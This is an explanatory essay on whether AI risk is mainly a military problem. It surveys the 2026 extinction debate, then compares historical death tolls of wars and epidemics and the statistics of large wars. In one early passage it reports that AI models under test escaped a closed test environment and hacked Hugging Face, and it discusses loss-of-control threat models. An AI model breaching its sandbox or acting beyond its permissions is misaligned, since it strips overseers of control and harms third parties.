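# War as history's recurring catastrophe, and whether AI risk is mainly a military problem

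## What does it mean to call AI risk a military problem?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that ordinarily requires human intelligence, such as interpreting images, writing computer code or planning a delivery route. Armed forces have used it for decades and have adopted it much faster in recent years. A field of research has also developed on the harm AI might do, which ranges from wrong decisions about individuals to the death of everyone. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether this harm is mainly a military matter. Those who think it is tend to argue from history that most killing on a very large scale has happened in wars, and that people have adapted one technology after another for that purpose. Their opponents think that AI could cause a catastrophe in peacetime, or that its worst effects will be slower and more ordinary than a catastrophe.

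The disagreement became a public quarrel in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him putting the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% within the next decade, and conceding that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had already given odds of 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and politicians responded.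 On 14 September Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a ban on superintelligence, told a conference in Washington that it was time to hit the brakes, and President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" the same day. In July, two members of the House had already proposed a law requiring the biggest AI firms to build an emergency off switch.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept on 28 September, Biddle (2026) thought that nearly everyone was worried about the wrong danger, since the world was asking whether rogue AI would end humanity but few people were asking this of the Department of Defense. Biddle found accounts of how a chatbot's successors might kill everyone vague, whereas CNN had just reported that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an analyst relied on a mistaken AI-generated report. Biddle wrote that this episode "could have genuinely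 led to the extinction of the species".

Biddle and Hubinger both talk about extinction, but they differ over the route to it and how to read the same evidence. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed that models under test broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, took this to show that advanced AI is likely to pursue interests of its own. Biddle likened such incidents to a test in which a guided missile veers off course after people have launched it, a frightening malfunction that doesn't require the missile to have bad intentions.

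### Kinds of danger, and some terms

Writers on AI risk usually have one or more of five kinds of danger in mind.

- Military use is what armed forces do with AI, for example in weapons, targeting, intelligence, cyber operations or command.
- Misuse is deliberate harm that criminals, terrorists or other people outside a state's armed forces do with AI, such as designing a pathogen.
- Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct.
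- Concentration of power occurs when AI lets a small group, in government or in business, gain a hold over everyone else that nobody can undo.
- Slow social harm builds up without any single disaster, for instance in health care, schooling or work.

Military AI includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, and decision-support systems, which only analyse data and recommend actions to a human commander or analyst. Public argument has mostly been about autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", but the software in Biddle's example is a decision-support system, since people read its output and ordered the ships to prepare.

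Whether some wars count as catastrophes depends on the threshold. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cite an influential definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which ten thousand deaths might be too few, but ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss would be enough. The chapter's own threshold is one million deaths across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. The higher figure is better for comparing war with pandemics and extinction, so "global catastrophe" here means an event that kills roughly ten million people or more, or does comparable harm across the world. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A great-power war has at least one of the most powerful states on each side.

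The five kinds of danger overlap, so which one seems largest depends partly on how disasters are classified. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes a case in which someone outside any government uses a hacking agent to take down part of the US power grid, and Americans might then blame China. Such attacks can be hard to trace. Hugging Face did not know who had broken into its systems until OpenAI admitted responsibility. If a war followed the grid attack, the catastrophe would have begun as misuse, but the deaths would have come from war. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, imagines two superintelligent systems destroying each other, and nearly all advanced technology, within hours. That could count as either war or loss of control. Classifying disasters by how the victims die will attribute more of them to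 war than classifying them by what started them, even if the facts are not in dispute. Classifying by how people die seems fairer here, since the military argument is about war as a way of killing, whatever starts it.

### The argument in premises

Biddle's article asserts a priority more than it argues for one. Spelled out, the reasoning behind it and behind similar writing goes roughly like this:

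1. The catastrophes that people have repeatedly inflicted on one another came mainly through war.
2. New technology has repeatedly made war deadlier.
3. AI is a technology of this kind.
4. Therefore the military risk from AI deserves priority over its other risks.

Maas and colleagues describe uncontrolled global war as one of the oldest images of total disaster, and say that scientific progress has steadily increased the violence armies can inflict. This is close to a scholarly version of the claims about war and technology, but they do not conclude that AI risk is mainly a military problem. Their chapter leaves out the dangers of much more advanced AI, though they call the study of those dangers critical.

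The claim about history covers only harm that people do to people. It excludes natural plagues, and whether it includes famines depends on how much one blames governments for them. It also provides no evidence about AI systems that act against everybody's wishes, because none existed until very recently. One would therefore expect war to account for most human-made killing in the historical record whether or not Hubinger is right.

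Technology has helped make war deadlier. Richard Gatling, for example, hoped his rapid-firing gun would save lives by letting armies use fewer soldiers, but it helped do the opposite. Forecasts based on this pattern, however, have a poor record. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) recalls that after the First World War, with its poison gas, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. Armies hardly used gas in the next war. Mueller uses this example to mock the fear of extinction by AI, but most of the failed prophecies he lists are about war, so they should cast at least as much doubt on the military argument.

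AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy as electricity did. Maas and colleagues list military applications from logistics and intelligence analysis to missile defence and uncrewed vehicles, and they cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz's judgement that most will be in areas such as logistics and training. Electricity also transformed armies, but hardly anyone would call its dangers primarily military. Showing that armed forces will use AI heavily is therefore not enough to show that AI risk is mainly a military problem.

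The argument's largest gap is between its three premises, which are all about war, and its conclusion, which compares war with other dangers. The conclusion needs a further premise, either that dangers with a long record should outrank dangers without one, or that someone has estimated the other dangers and found them smaller. Most of the real disagreement seems to be about this missing premise.

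### Three meanings of "primarily military"

People who call AI risk mainly a military problem may mean that most of the expected harm from AI comes through war, that most work on AI risk should focus on military uses of AI, or that defence institutions should be in charge of the problem. Writers easily shift from one of these claims to another, but none of them implies the others.

The harm claim concerns expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. A 10% chance of losing a world population of about eight billion comes to 800 million expected deaths. An AI-triggered war that killed one billion people would have to be 80% likely to match that. So anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and expects extinction to come by some route other than war has to reject the harm claim. But if the chance of extinction is 0.1%,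 the expected toll drops to eight million, which is less than the ten million expected from a 1% chance of the same war. These last figures are invented, and the calculation counts only people alive today, but the comparison depends heavily on the probability of extinction, for which there is no track record.

The effort claim also depends on how much good an additional researcher or dollar would do. Maas and colleagues found that research on global catastrophic risk had, with a few exceptions, paid little attention to military uses of AI. If that neglect persists, more work on military uses could be worthwhile even for someone who thinks loss of control is the larger danger. Conversely, someone might think war is the greatest danger and still work on something else, because they believe great powers will not accept limits on their weapons but companies might accept limits on their products.

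The authority claim is the one governments act on. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, which Techdirt described as treating them like weapons. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, objects to this framing, arguing that once AI becomes a "national security" issue it acquires the status of nuclear weapons, and officials deem it too important for the public to meddle in. But Klippenstein thinks the US spy agencies are basically right that AI magnifies existing threats, including war.

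One can therefore accept the harm claim and reject the authority claim, and there is a decent reason to do so. Suppose most of the danger does come through war, because commanders trust faulty software or rivals rush to deploy it. The danger then arises in the institutions that buy and use the software, so it would make sense to want courts, legislatures or a civilian regulator to oversee them, much as one would not ask a chemical company to inspect itself. Biddle's complaint is consistent with this view, since Biddle describes the Department of Defense as a neglected source of danger and does not propose putting it in charge of preventing that danger.

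Someone who fears loss of control above all might still, without contradiction, want defence institutions in charge, because they have money and long experience guarding dangerous technology. Many people with a defence background do have this fear. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. It is less clear whether such institutions could judge the risk independently, because the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies include "risk forecasting" by the companies themselves, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts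 that the companies have the expertise the contracts attribute to them.

### Who holds which position

Biddle can represent the view that military use is the first concern. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes a related view in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview that starts from the fact that AI already helps direct weapons that kill people. For the view that loss of control is the first concern, the representative can be Hubinger.

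In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) takes a position close to Biddle's but not quite the same. Franzen expects that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and is much more afraid of people who use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Those people include armies, but also terrorists and governments that turn AI on their own citizens, and neither of these last two threats requires a war.

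Other critics of the extinction warnings see the AI industry itself as the danger. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, worries about concentration of power, because technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), calls the existential claims overblown and says the real issue is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), emphasizes slow social harm, which he argues is already visible without a catastrophe. Several of these accounts treat war as one harm among others. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing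 Harms of AI*, lists "AI war machines" alongside data centres.

Others think the military danger is having too little AI. When more than 1,300 AI workers called on the United States to slow development, some in the Trump administration responded, "What about China?", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They feared losing a lead of about six months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares part of this view. In a statement quoted in The Nation (2026), he spoke of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, even as the company insisted on limits to what the US military could do with Claude.

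Some people treat AI risk as both a military problem and a broader one. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (turntrout) describes quitting after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon despite its AI laboratory's 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, Torres (2026) lists both the Hugging Face break-in and the Chinese ship as reasons to shut down the AI companies' systems.

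## Has war been history's main recurring catastrophe?

The military argument begins with the claim that war has been the main way people have repeatedly inflicted catastrophe on one another. Some writers go further. In *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History*, the scientist Smil calls the record "unequivocal" and holds that natural catastrophes and epidemics together took fewer lives than man-made death, which includes massacres and killings by governments as well as wars. Biddle's argument doesn't need a claim this strong, but the stronger claim is worth testing first because it compares war with disease.

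### The largest death tolls

Estimates for the same catastrophe can differ by a factor of ten or more, especially before 1500.

| Catastrophe | Low estimate (millions of deaths) | High estimate (millions of deaths) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | 5.6 | 100 | 3–47% |
| Mongol conquests, 13th century | 20 | 60 | 5–15% |
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 20 | 200 | 5–51% |
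| Depopulation of the Americas, 1492–1600 | 39 | 72 | 8–16% |
| Taiping war in China, 1851–1864 | 20 | 30 | 1.6–2.4% |
| First World War | 19 | no separate figure | 1% |
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | 17 | 100 | 1–5% |
| Second World War | 41 | 65 | 1.8–2.8% |
| Both world wars together | 59 | 100 | 3–5% |
| Chinese famine, 1959–1961 | 15 | 55 | 0.5–1.8% |

The shares up to the Taiping war use the world populations for each period in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), such as 213 million in 541 and 392 million at the time of the Black Death. The 1918 share uses 1.8 billion, from Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020). The figures for the Mongol conquests and the Chinese famine, and the upper figure for the Taiping war, are the ones general histories usually repeat. The Mongol figures are probably the weakest, because they come from Chinese censuses, and a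 census taken after a conquest misses people who fled as well as people who died.

The upper figure for the plague of Justinian can't be right. Fabiano, in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, estimates that Europe, North Africa and the Middle East together had about 54 million inhabitants in the year 500, so a plague there could not have killed 100 million within a few years. White and Mordechai (2020), in *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, trace such "maximalist" estimates to anecdotes in ancient texts and simple comparisons with the Black Death. *The Justinianic Plague*, which draws on papyri, coins, inscriptions and ancient pollen, also concludes that earlier scholars exaggerated the death toll. The low figure, from *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, covers only the first wave and assumes that the whole Byzantine empire lost the same share of its people as its capital, a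 fifth.

Fabiano thinks the Black Death killed about 10% of the world's people. This total includes a third of Europeans, who made up 5.5% of humanity, and another 1.5% from similar losses in the Middle East and North Africa. China would add 3% if its people died at half Europe's rate. An earlier literature review by Luke Muehlhauser estimated 5% to 15%, but Fabiano finds the low end unlikely because it assumes that nobody died in Asia. More recent work on parish and tax records suggests that Europe lost 50% to 60% of its people, about 50 million, according to Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023). Using 55% for Europe in Fabiano's calculation raises the world total to about 14%, still far below the popular figure of 200 million deaths, which would have been half of humanity.

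The American figures come from *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019), which combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that the population fell from about 60.5 million in 1492 to 6 million in 1600. This net fall reflects missing births as well as deaths. In *The Hidden Victims*, the economic historian Ó Gráda considers the estimate behind the low figures for the world wars almost certainly too low, and puts the dead of both wars at 100 million, 65 million of them civilians. Gapminder's *Deaths in wars* gives 65 million deaths for the Second World War alone.

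The Second World War may have killed more people than any other event on record, if the lower estimates for the Black Death, the Americas and the 1918 influenza are right. But absolute numbers make recent events look worse, because more people were alive to die. Share of population seems a better measure of how close a catastrophe came to ruining the world, and by that measure the Black Death and the depopulation of the Americas were several times worse than either world war. Among wars, only the Mongol conquests might compare. Prehistoric warfare could be another candidate. Fabiano describes genetic studies that found a 60% to 80% fall in the number of men leaving descendants, starting around 10,000 BC, and the main proposed explanation is constant war between early settlements. But men can fail to leave descendants without dying young, for instance if the winners of those wars fathered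 most of the children.

Smil's claim holds up better over the last two centuries. The wars that Smil thinks changed the world order, from Napoleon's to the Second World War, killed about 95 million people. The epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list that began between 1800 and 2000 killed about 116 million, or 75 million with the lowest estimate for the 1918 influenza. But the list omits many epidemic deaths. Its entries for six cholera pandemics total less than 3 million, whereas Our World in Data reports at least 23 million cholera deaths in India alone between 1865 and 1947. So the great wars and the great epidemics killed roughly equal numbers of people, even in the period when war should look worst. Smil's broader category, which includes smaller wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao, probably accounts for more deaths than epidemics over these two centuries, but it covers much more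 than war.

### The problem of attribution

All of these tolls count each death under one cause. But war spreads disease and causes famine, and governments kill their own people in peacetime.

Ó Gráda thinks that famines caused by the world wars may have killed 30 million people, which would make them the largest single cause of death in those wars. The World Peace Foundation's *Hidden Victims of the Extended World War 1914-1945* makes the stronger claim that hunger killed as many people in each war as direct violence did. That is hard to reconcile with Ó Gráda's estimate of 35 million dead combatants, unless a great many of them also starved, as Soviet prisoners of war did.

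Some of these famines happened far from the main fighting. VoxEU gives a best guess of 2.1 million deaths in Bengal, along with about 2 million in the Chinese province of Henan and 1 million in Vietnam. The Bengal harvest fell only moderately short, and the economist Amartya Sen blamed traders who held back rice and buyers who panicked, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013). The panic might never have started without the war, but a historian could fairly blame the Bengal deaths on war, colonial government or a failed market.

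Many statistical studies avoid the problem by counting only battle deaths, those that fighting causes directly, which makes wars look much smaller. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) uses a version of the Correlates of War database in which 662 wars between 1816 and 2007 account for about 40 million deaths, less than half of what Ó Gráda counts for two of those wars. Leaving out everyone who starved seems too strict, since blockade and siege are ways of fighting. Including everyone who would have lived in a world at peace is fairer in principle, but it requires guessing what would have happened in that world.

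Peacetime killing also complicates the claim that war is the main man-made catastrophe. The Chinese famine of 1959–1961 followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivise farms and industrialise the countryside, and China was not fighting a major war. Smil describes what Stalin and Mao did as undeclared wars against their own peoples, with a combined toll above 70 million by even the most conservative estimates. If that counts as war, then nearly any mass killing by a state does, and the claim becomes true by definition. The figure is also doubtful as a minimum, because some estimates of the Chinese famine, probably the largest item in the total, are as low as 15 million.

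Famines in general are hard to classify neatly by cause. Our World in Data estimates that they have killed 128 million people since the 1860s, and finds that wars or totalitarian regimes caused many of the worst ones in the twentieth century. Its *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025) presents the World Peace Foundation's catalogue, which lists four triggers (adverse climate, government policy, armed conflict and genocide), with the caveat that a famine rarely has just one cause.

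The depopulation of the Americas may be the hardest case to classify. Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause, and they calculate that disease alone could have caused most of the deaths. If eight new diseases each kill 30% of the people still alive, only about 6% survive. But they also describe how the conquest made the epidemics deadlier through warfare, slavery, forced relocation and hunger. Whether the depopulation counts mainly as a catastrophe of war or of disease depends on how many people the same diseases would have killed without the conquest.

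### The First World War and the influenza of 1918

The First World War and the influenza pandemic overlapped, so they show how much attribution can matter. Counted separately, the war killed about 18.7 million people. For the pandemic, Our World in Data gives published estimates of 17.4 million, 24.7 to 39.3 million, and 50 to 100 million. The pandemic was deadlier than the war by all but the lowest of these estimates, which puts it slightly below the war, and at 100 million deaths it killed about five times as many people.

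The lowest figure comes from a study described in Nivel's *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018). Nivel, a Dutch health research institute, used mortality statistics from the time and regards anything above 25 million as unrealistic. Fabiano finds this persuasive, partly because a much higher toll should have caused a population drop visible in censuses, and nobody has found one. The highest figure comes from *Updating the accounts* (2002), which estimated about 50 million deaths and suggested the true toll might be twice that. Fabiano points out that the article doesn't justify the doubling.

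However, old mortality records can miss many deaths. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used prefecture population counts instead of death registrations and found a loss of about 2 million people, at least four times the earlier estimates. If other countries' records were as poor, Nivel's ceiling is too low. Chandra also writes that the pandemic killed more people than both world wars combined, but this claim is much less secure, because the low end of Chandra's range, 25 million, is below the toll of the Second World War alone, and even 100 million would only equal Ó Gráda's total for the two wars.

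The war clearly made the pandemic worse. Armies moved infected men around the world and crowded them into camps. Governments at war suppressed reports of the disease to protect morale, while newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely, which is why it became known as the Spanish flu. After four years of war, many people were hungry or ill, and states had spent heavily on fighting. But the virus also reached Samoa and the Alaskan wilderness, and influenza pandemics have occurred without a world war. The one that began in 1889 killed about 4 million people, when doctors also had no antibiotics. The viruses differed, so this comparison proves little, but it is consistent with the war having multiplied the death toll.

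If every influenza death counted as a war death, the First World War would have killed between 36 million and 119 million people, and the upper figure exceeds the toll of the Second World War. Counting them all surely overstates the military argument, but the war would rank above influenza even if it caused a much smaller share of those deaths. It would need to have caused 21% of them if the pandemic killed 32 million people, and about 41% if it killed 100 million. Better death records would narrow the range of total deaths, but they could not settle the war's share, because that depends on how many people the virus would have killed in peacetime.

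### Are wars more extreme than epidemics?

A single ranking depends on a handful of events, so statisticians have studied events of all sizes to see whether their harm has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total. If war had a heavier tail than disease, a military catastrophe could deserve special attention even though past epidemics killed as many people.

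The usual model of death tolls is a power law, in which the probability that an event kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−α) for large x. The smaller the exponent α, the more common large events are relative to small ones. When α is 1, events that kill at least ten times as many people happen a tenth as often. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of past events keeps jumping as larger ones occur.

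Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million, because a few plagues account for most of the deaths. They estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62, so an epidemic ten times as deadly would be only about four times as rare.

An infinite average makes no literal sense, as an epidemic cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by transforming each toll y into

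φ(y) = L − H log((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll that counts and H is the world's population. Tolls far below H hardly change, while tolls close to H stretch towards infinity. They fitted the tail to the transformed figures and then converted the result back. For epidemics that kill more than about 200,000 people, this gave an expected toll of 20.1 million, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million in the data. The past average, in other words, understates the risk.

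Some of Cirillo and Taleb's death tolls are unreliable. They put the plague of Justinian at 62.5 million deaths in two years, which is more than Fabiano's figure for everyone living in the affected regions. They put COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, the count in April 2020. Our World in Data estimates that it had caused about 27 million excess deaths by November 2023, which would make it the fifth largest epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list. They checked their result by varying every toll by up to 20% and by dropping up to seven epidemics at random, and the exponent stayed below 1, but the errors in the Justinian and COVID-19 tolls are much larger than 20%.

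In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found the evidence for a power law inconclusive. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite average and in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fit the data at least as well. Artificial data drawn from a log-normal showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. The power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Its exponent was also unstable, at 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths and higher for larger ones.

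This matters less in practice than it might seem. With Corral's own parameters, the average epidemic in the log-normal model kills more than 20 million people, several times the average in the data. Both models imply that the worst epidemic so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible. They differ most on death tolls larger than any on record, where there is no data to choose between them.

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti report exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 for deaths in conflicts and 1.48 to 1.81 for deaths in disasters. These exponents describe the probability of a given toll rather than of at least that toll, so one has to subtract 1 before comparing them with the others.

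| Events | Exponent α | How much rarer is an event ten times as deadly? |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.62 | About 4 times |
| Epidemics above 33,000 deaths (Corral) | 0.34 | About 2 times |
| Wars and other conflicts (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 0.54–0.64 | 3.5 to 4.4 times |
| Disasters (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 0.48–0.81 | 3 to 6.5 times |

On these figures, war does not have a distinctively heavy tail. The estimates for wars and epidemics are close partly by luck, since the standard error on Cirillo and Taleb's tail parameter is 0.52, which allows exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti did not test whether another curve would fit equally well, so Corral's objection may apply to wars too. Their disaster database also records only 38 million deaths from 1900 to 2013, too few to include both the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS. Even so, nothing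 here suggests that war is more prone to extremes than disease. The long gap since the last world war is weak evidence of safety, just as the long gap before COVID-19 was.

### Which version of the premise survives?

War has not been history's main recurring catastrophe if the measure is how many people died. The worst epidemics have killed a larger share of humanity than the worst wars, and even in the last two centuries the great epidemics have killed roughly as many people as the great wars.

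Wars and massacres have been more frequent than epidemics among events that killed at least a million people, but not among those that killed ten million or more, the scale of a global catastrophe. Since 1850, three wars have killed at least ten million people: the Taiping war and the two world wars. Four epidemics have done so (the third plague pandemic, the 1918 influenza, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19), although the plague and HIV took decades. The Chinese famine of 1959–1961 also killed more than ten million, and another in northern China in the 1870s probably did. Smil names eleven wars and massacres, nearly all in the twentieth century, that each killed more than a million people without changing the course of world history. Cirillo and Taleb list only five epidemics that began in that century and killed at least a million.

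The claim that war has been history's main recurring catastrophe holds up best when it is limited to deliberate harm, which is also the version the military argument uses. No other deliberate activity has killed so many people in so many centuries. But killing by governments in peacetime is a serious rival. Ó Gráda's total for the two world wars, excluding famine deaths, is about 70 million, no more than Smil's figure for Stalin and Mao. Smil's figure is probably too high, and much of it is famine that Mao's government caused without clearly intending it, so war likely still ranks first. Its lead is too small to justify treating deliberate mass killing as a problem about armies alone. Stalin and Mao did most of their killing after they had secured power over their own populations, and the AI danger that most resembles this is concentration of power.

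## How likely is another very large war, and how bad could it be?

The history of war is relevant to AI mainly if very large wars are still likely. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of numerical weather forecasting, looked for patterns in the wars of 1820 to 1945. He concluded that wars begin at roughly random intervals and that their sizes have a heavy tail. Researchers still argue about both conclusions.

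### Richardson's two findings

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both conclusions on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The data include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and they don't count other deaths.

"Random intervals" means the chance of a new war starting is the same every year, however long it has been since the last one. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of up to 18 years, and Clauset found that a constant rate could plausibly have produced these gaps.

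For the sizes, the formula is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α−1)

where X is the number of battle deaths in a war, x is the size one is asking about, and x_min is the smallest size at which the pattern holds. The parameter α sets how fast wars become rarer as they get larger, and is higher by 1 than the exponents given earlier for epidemics. Clauset estimated α at 1.53 and x_min at 7,061 battle deaths, a threshold that 51 of the 95 wars reached. The comparable exponent is therefore 0.53, about as heavy a tail as epidemics have.

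The Second World War caused 16,634,907 battle deaths in this data, or 2,356 times the threshold, x_min. Raising 2,356 to the power −0.53 gives 0.0163, so about one in 61 wars above the threshold should be at least that deadly. Only 51 of the 95 wars reached the threshold, so the chance that any new war will be that deadly is 0.0163 × 51/95, or 0.9% (one in 114). With a new war every 1.91 years, the expected wait is 114 × 1.91, or about 218 years. The chance of at least one such war in a century is 37%.

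| Battle deaths | Chance that a new war is at least this deadly | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 26 | 49 years |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 1 in 114 | 218 years |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,900 years |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 1 in 3,000 | 5,800 years |

Clauset's estimate for a war as deadly as the Second World War is higher, at 43% per century, or one every 161 years. Clauset fitted the curve to many random resamplings of the wars and averaged the results, and the samples with heavier tails pull the average up. The simple calculation is very sensitive to α, and gives waits from 127 to 375 years within Clauset's margin of error.

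The formula counts only battle deaths, but the Second World War's total death toll was about four times its battle deaths. At that ratio, a war becomes a global catastrophe at about 2.5 million battle deaths, and the formula gives one such war every 80 years. If only one civilian died for each soldier, it would give one every 115 years. The 181 years of data include two such wars, the world wars, so the formula fits reasonably well.

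However, the formula gives every new war the same one-in-114 chance, whether it is a border war between two small states or a war between the United States and China, which can't be right. It may describe wars on average and still be badly wrong about a particular one.

### How wars become so large

Some wars might be very large because they start with intense fighting, last a long time, or intensify. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. It found that large wars escalated after they began. They did not typically start with intense fighting, and they were not unusually long.

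The study calculates an escalation factor for each year of a war by dividing the next year's deaths by that year's. The most common factor was 1, meaning no change, partly because the data often spread a war's total deaths evenly over its years. But each further year of fighting carried about a 10% chance that the death rate would double and a 1% chance that it would rise tenfold or more. These changes multiply, so two or three years of sharp escalation in a row can turn an ordinary war into an enormous one.

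Civil wars that killed more than about 500 people a year tended to subside. Large wars between states were as likely to escalate as to subside, perhaps because states can conscript soldiers, raise taxes and draw in allies. This difference is only a tendency, since the Taiping war, one of the deadliest on record, was a civil war. The evidence on wars between states is also thin, consisting of 97 year-to-year changes in 18 conflicts. To match the sizes of wars since 1823, Clauset and colleagues had to start their simulated wars at 20 times the size of civil wars and let them escalate twice a year.

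### Why past averages are too low

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, looked much further back, at 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The death tolls include civilians and, in a few cases, people whom governments such as Stalin's killed outside war. Cirillo and Taleb scaled each toll to the world population of 2015, so a war that killed 1% of humanity in any century counts as 72 million deaths.

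Among conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths on this scale, the observed average toll was 17.7 million. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average, which they call the shadow mean, is 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other thresholds, their estimate was 1.9 to 2.9 times the observed average.

The gap arises because much of the average in a heavy-tailed distribution comes from events so rare that a few hundred examples will probably include none. Suppose one war in a thousand killed a billion people. Such wars would add a million deaths to the average, but a list of 565 wars would have a 57% chance of containing none, and its average would then be too low.

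To estimate the missing part, Cirillo and Taleb used the same transformation they later applied to epidemics. The tail stayed very heavy in more than 99% of the trials in which they randomly dropped up to a tenth of the large conflicts. But the shadow mean depends on the assumption that the fitted curve continues past every known war, up to one that kills everyone. The worst conflict in their data by share of population, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of the world's people. That figure may be far too high, since they warn that the usual toll for another Chinese war, the An Lushan rebellion, could be ten times too large.

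Their estimates of the time between large conflicts rest on fewer assumptions. Without scaling, conflicts that killed at least ten million people began 133 years apart on average, and those that killed at least 50 million began 346 years apart. With scaling, the averages drop to 52 and 104 years. Individual gaps typically differed from the average by about the length of the average, so a gap of several decades is not unusual.

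### Has war declined?

The great powers have not fought an all-out war with one another since 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this long peace is part of a much older decline in violence. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) lists the forces that proponents of this view usually cite, such as democracy, alliances, trade and international organisations. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds nuclear deterrence. It also notes that the share of countries that are democracies has risen from under 10% in 1945 to about half, and that world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014.

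Pinker does not deny that war deaths have a heavy tail. In a passage that *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes, he calls a war with 100 million deaths extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019). He examined many measures of war and found no evidence of a long-term decline in any of them, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war*. He attributed the apparent declines to luck, and found that a small war is as likely as ever to become a very big one.

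According to a review on the website of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), this last part of Braumoeller's case is weak. He failed to show that the tail of the distribution of war sizes had a different slope after the Second World War, and then concluded that the whole distribution was the same, although several papers had found a break around 1950. The criticism seems fair, because with so few large wars, a statistical test could easily miss a real change.

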